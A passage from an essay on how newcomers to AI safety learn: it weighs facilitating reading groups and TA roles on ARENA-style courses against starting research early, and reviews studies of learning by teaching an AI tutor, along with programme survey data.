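People can lead a discussion with less knowledge, though this has drawbacks. Ninell and the other Berkeley facilitators were taking the course for the first time. Conversations ranged freely, but the groups felt less secure and left more questions unanswered. Ninell concluded that facilitators should ideally have finished the course already, but that a group is still worth running without facilitators who have. The organisers of another reading group, which covered seven weeks of the same curriculum in a weekend, recommended having at least one experienced person. They worried that small misunderstandings would build on each other if nobody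 could correct them.

A journal club presenter can also pass on mistakes, especially when most of the audience hasn't read the paper closely. One commenter on *How to run a high-energy reading group* had seen presenters criticise papers they hadn't fully understood, with no author there to reply. A presenter who explains a mistaken view aloud and hears no objection may leave more confident in it.

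Munich guards against this by having an experienced scientist at every session. Lonsdale and colleagues prefer a group with varied backgrounds, in which somebody usually knows the topic well. A group can also invite the author. The BlueDot Evals Reading Group, for example, scheduled Jonathan Bostock for 27 October 2026 to present a paper he had co-written. Having the author present makes errors less likely but takes away a newcomer's turn. A club could instead let the newcomer present, then email the author any questions that nobody in the room could answer.

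## The case for doing research instead

Someone who spends eight hours preparing a talk gives up what those hours would have produced in their best other use, which might be running an experiment. Most experiments on learning by teaching compare it with studying, but for someone who wants to become a researcher, the comparison with research matters more.

Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability (how AI models work internally) at Google DeepMind, argues for starting research early. In a guide he updated in September 2025, he allows at most a month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics. In that time, a learner builds a small language model, learns a few core techniques and reads some papers. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and later moves on to sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda thinks academics often go wrong by reading for months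 before they write any code.

His reason is that people learn by trying something and finding out whether it worked, so they should start with the skills that give the fastest feedback. In one of his exercises, the learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the model's internal activity for each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. Adding the difference back while the model writes should make its text happier, and a second model can check whether it does, so a learner who has made a mistake may well find out the same afternoon.

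A facilitator who explains this technique to a group gets feedback mainly on the explanation. The session won't show whether the facilitator could make the technique work, pick a good use for it or notice that an exciting result came from a bug. Nanda expects skills that take longer to learn, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing, to come from research experience. He also considers public research the best credential for finding a mentor or a job. A learner could finish at least one of Nanda's small projects in the 30 or so hours it takes to lead one group on BlueDot's technical course.

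Researchers also have to explain things, so they can get some of the benefit of explaining without running a group. Nanda says people often understand what a project was about only when they write it up, and he advises them to paraphrase a mentor's ideas and ask for corrections.

However, Nanda is writing about a field that he considers unusually easy to learn alone, with plenty of teaching materials, modest computing needs and quick feedback. These advantages are much weaker in governance and conceptual research. If a policy memo misreads a law or recommends something no official would do, its writer needs other people to point out the problem, and a good discussion group can do that in an hour. The argument for skipping teaching is therefore weaker in these areas, though newcomers can still learn by doing, for example by writing a two-page memo or a reply to a paper and bringing the draft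 to the group they lead.

### The argument over ARENA's lessons

In 2026, people involved in ARENA debated whether its participants should spend their time on research instead of exercises. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS who had been a participant and a TA at ARENA proposed replacing the taught weeks with an optional week on research engineering followed by four one-week research sprints. Applicants would already need to know the material in ARENA's notebooks. The manager argued that the exercises are small and self-contained, with tests that check the answer, while researchers have to decide for themselves what to test and how.

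JamesH, replying for ARENA, liked the idea of sprints but wanted them to be a separate programme. He thought less structured work would probably require more help from TAs, at least for people early in their careers. Another commenter agreed, and expected participants to lose hours to technical faults and to need 20- to 30-hour projects with concrete goals. JamesH also pointed out that people generally struggle to work through ARENA's materials alone, so a programme that required those materials might not get many applicants.

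The two sides partly agreed. JamesH expected sprints to work better than the taught weeks for people who had already learned the material, and the proposer accepted that ARENA was better than no ARENA. They also agreed that the comparison was hard to measure. In some unpublished work on applicants near the cut-off, ARENA found that attending affected what they did next, but JamesH acknowledged that this could be because a place at ARENA impresses other programmes.

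His point about people struggling alone matters here because what someone gives up by teaching depends on what they would otherwise do with the time, and many people who intend to do research don't start. Lucy and Josh twice tried to get participants in UBC's introductory course to do projects. Nobody completed one during the reading break, and only two people came to a small hackathon in the week before final exams. The timing was poor and the hackathon had no mentors, so this isn't a fair test of research sprints. Still, a weekly group gives its leader a deadline that a private project doesn't.

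One former participant, who later completed MATS, said that solving ARENA's exercises had not improved their research much. They placed more value on the confidence and relationships they gained. The exchange was about participants, and nobody in it compared the progress of TAs with that of researchers. But if doing the exercises adds little to research skill, helping other people do them probably doesn't add much either.

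When the proposer became a TA, they had worked through only two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant, so they skimmed the beginnings of the others until they could explain the main ideas and get people unstuck. They felt they had gained a good share of what participants got from those notebooks without doing a single exercise. This suggests that assisting can be a quick way to learn technical material, but the proposer thinks new researchers mostly lack other skills.

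Teaching on a research sprint might help more with those skills. Under the proposal, people on programmes such as MATS would each mentor a project for a week, practising mentoring without committing to it for months. They would help choose a question and design an experiment, much like the graduate students whose research proposals improved in the 2011 study by Feldon and colleagues.

### How organisers judge their own time

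Justice, who ran UBC's ARENA-based programme, recommends that AI safety researchers do research instead of facilitating. He makes an exception for people who can give up a Saturday without doing worse research the following week, since he finds helping with exercises less tiring than solving them. He would have preferred to be paid to work on AI safety directly, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, had rejected his application. Otherwise he would have been a TA on a university course, which would have left him less time for research than running the programme did.

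Lucy and Josh recommend organising to people who are early in their AI safety careers, want to build a community where none exists, or want to learn by teaching. They were in roughly this position themselves when their group began, as final-year undergraduates. Even so, they warn organisers to make time for their own careers, and sometimes to put their careers ahead of the group.

Introductory teaching can easily take up time meant for research. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the two groups enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly introductory reading groups in autumn 2022. The organisers had planned to spend more of their time on machine learning skills and research. They later listed their excessive focus on introductory programmes as a mistake, because it took effort away from engineering practice and advanced reading groups. MIT's group neglected advanced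 meetings for its most enthusiastic members until late in the term. Someone leading such a group may spend months explaining things they already know.

A commenter who had helped start a group at the University of Southern California guessed how a technically strong student who had finished the introductory course could best use their time. They ranked research first, then outreach and facilitating, then attending reading groups.

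One of the organisers was more cautious about research. They doubted that students would get much from their own project ideas, especially without mentors, and worried that a frustrating project could put people off the field. For a group without experienced mentors, they recommended training in machine learning instead. Nanda is more open to people starting alone, but he also calls a good mentor a major accelerator. So a newcomer with a mentor and a project has a much stronger reason to turn down a teaching role than one with neither.

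### Explaining to an AI system

People who mainly want to practise explaining may not need a group. Nanda suggests giving a language model a reference paper, describing each core technique to it, and asking what is wrong with the description. The learner revises until everything is right. Because feedback from models tends to be flattering, he recommends presenting the description as someone else's and saying that it seems a bit off.

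This is quick, and the model may catch mistakes that a room of beginners would miss. But research on AI tutors doesn't yet show how much people learn from this kind of help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of tutoring by large language models and finds that it can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured and how engaged the learner is. The review found much less evidence on whether people remember the material later or can apply it elsewhere.

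Other researchers have had students teach a model that plays a beginner. The most relevant experiment is by Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, because its 36 participants were computer science students working on AI topics. Each student taught one topic to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and had the same model tutor them on another. For example, a student might teach it about transformers, the design behind most language models, and learn about another type of neural network from it. Each conversation was meant to last at least 25 minutes.

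The students typically wrote about twice as many words when they taught, but their quiz scores were no different. The median was 10 out of 10 for both topics, so the quiz was too easy to reveal a benefit from either method. The students had also covered the topics in class beforehand.

Arun and colleagues found that students admitted a gap in their understanding or showed openness to correction in about 24% of their messages when the model was tutoring them, compared with about 10% when they were teaching. The researchers suggest that people feel freer to be uncertain when they are learning. If so, Nanda's version, in which the model criticises the explanation, may expose misunderstandings better than pretending to teach a novice.

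*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) tested memory over a longer period. Ten university students learned some English words by explaining them to GPT-4o and other words with a similar system that had no language model. After three and seven days, they generally remembered more of the words they had taught. However, one student scored 60 percentage points lower on a test after teaching and found the process stressful, and several said the model repeated its questions. A study of ten people learning vocabulary is weak evidence of how well this would work for AI safety.

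Programming is closer to what a technical newcomer needs. In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024), learners who taught a ChatGPT agent gained knowledge and programming ability but did not get significantly better at correcting errors. That is a serious gap for anyone hoping to teach a chatbot instead of working as a TA on a coding course, because finding errors is a large part of a TA's job.

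It is also hard to make a model behave like a beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models told to act as novices tend to drift towards expert answers. A student may then think a poor explanation worked when the model already knew the answer. Yang, Pujara and Li (2025), in *Learning by Teaching*, avoided this by setting problems the model couldn't solve without the student's help. In one, the student had to define an invented computer instruction that swaps two numbers and then adds them. Students on their undergraduate course did better than earlier cohorts, but the researchers did not assign students at random, so the cohorts may have differed in other ways.

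A learner can copy this by explaining to a chatbot something that wasn't in its training data, such as an unexpected result from their own experiment. Even then, they lack the pressure to do the reading that a facilitator gets from a scheduled group meeting.

### What programmes record about their teachers

Cambridge EA asked the 28 facilitators of its summer 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course what they had gained, and published a review of the 15 responses. The respondents reported learning a lot of new things, understanding the literature better, enjoying the work and helping the field grow. On average, they had already done 68% of the core readings and 38% of the further readings, so most had something left to learn.

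The facilitators spent an average of 2.6 hours a week outside sessions. Including the 1.5-hour discussion, someone with one group spent an average of 4.1 hours a week, or about 29 hours over the seven weeks. Participants averaged 4.8 hours a week. Facilitating was therefore a fairly quick way to revisit the material, at least for people who already knew much of it. But the review includes no test scores or before-and-after ratings for facilitators, and the 13 who didn't reply may have gained less.

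ARENA has better records on its participants than on its TAs. It surveyed all 26 participants at the start and end of its May to June 2026 round, and their average rating of their own ability in evaluations, for example, rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. It also based its autumn 2025 results on surveys of participants. It reported no similar survey of the four TAs in the 2026 round. Giving TAs the same forms would take almost no effort, although a handful of self-ratings would still be weak evidence.

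Participants also gain more than knowledge. ARENA asked them for the most valuable thing they had gained, and they could give more than one answer. Of the 39 answers, 18 were about machine learning skills and knowledge, 12 about personal connections, 5 about confidence and 4 about career prospects. TAs work in the same building and meet many of the same people, so they may benefit from the contacts even if they learn little.

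Contacts seem to have been among the main benefits of organising at UBC. Few people in Vancouver worked on AI safety, and running the group led some of its organisers to conferences, workshops and fellowships elsewhere. Lucy and Josh say that the credential of being a group leader makes it easier to approach professionals. Someone in London or Berkeley could probably meet the same people through a research project or at events. In a city with no AI safety organisations, starting a group may be more practical.

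Later success is poor evidence that a role taught someone much, because organisers try to choose people who were likely to succeed anyway. The ARENA proposal mentions at least four people who won places on competitive fellowships after ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, but the proposer suspected that they would have had a very good chance without ARBOx. Six participants in ARENA's 2026 round finished with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the round began.

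Selection effects are probably even stronger among teachers. All but one of the facilitators in the Harvard and MIT groups had already done research on their group's topic, and BlueDot now asks for relevant experience. If many former facilitators become researchers, this may just reflect whom the programmes chose. Comparing facilitators a programme only just accepted with people it only just rejected could help, as in ARENA's approach of looking at applicants near the cut-off. The programme would need to test what both groups had learned as well as where they ended up working.
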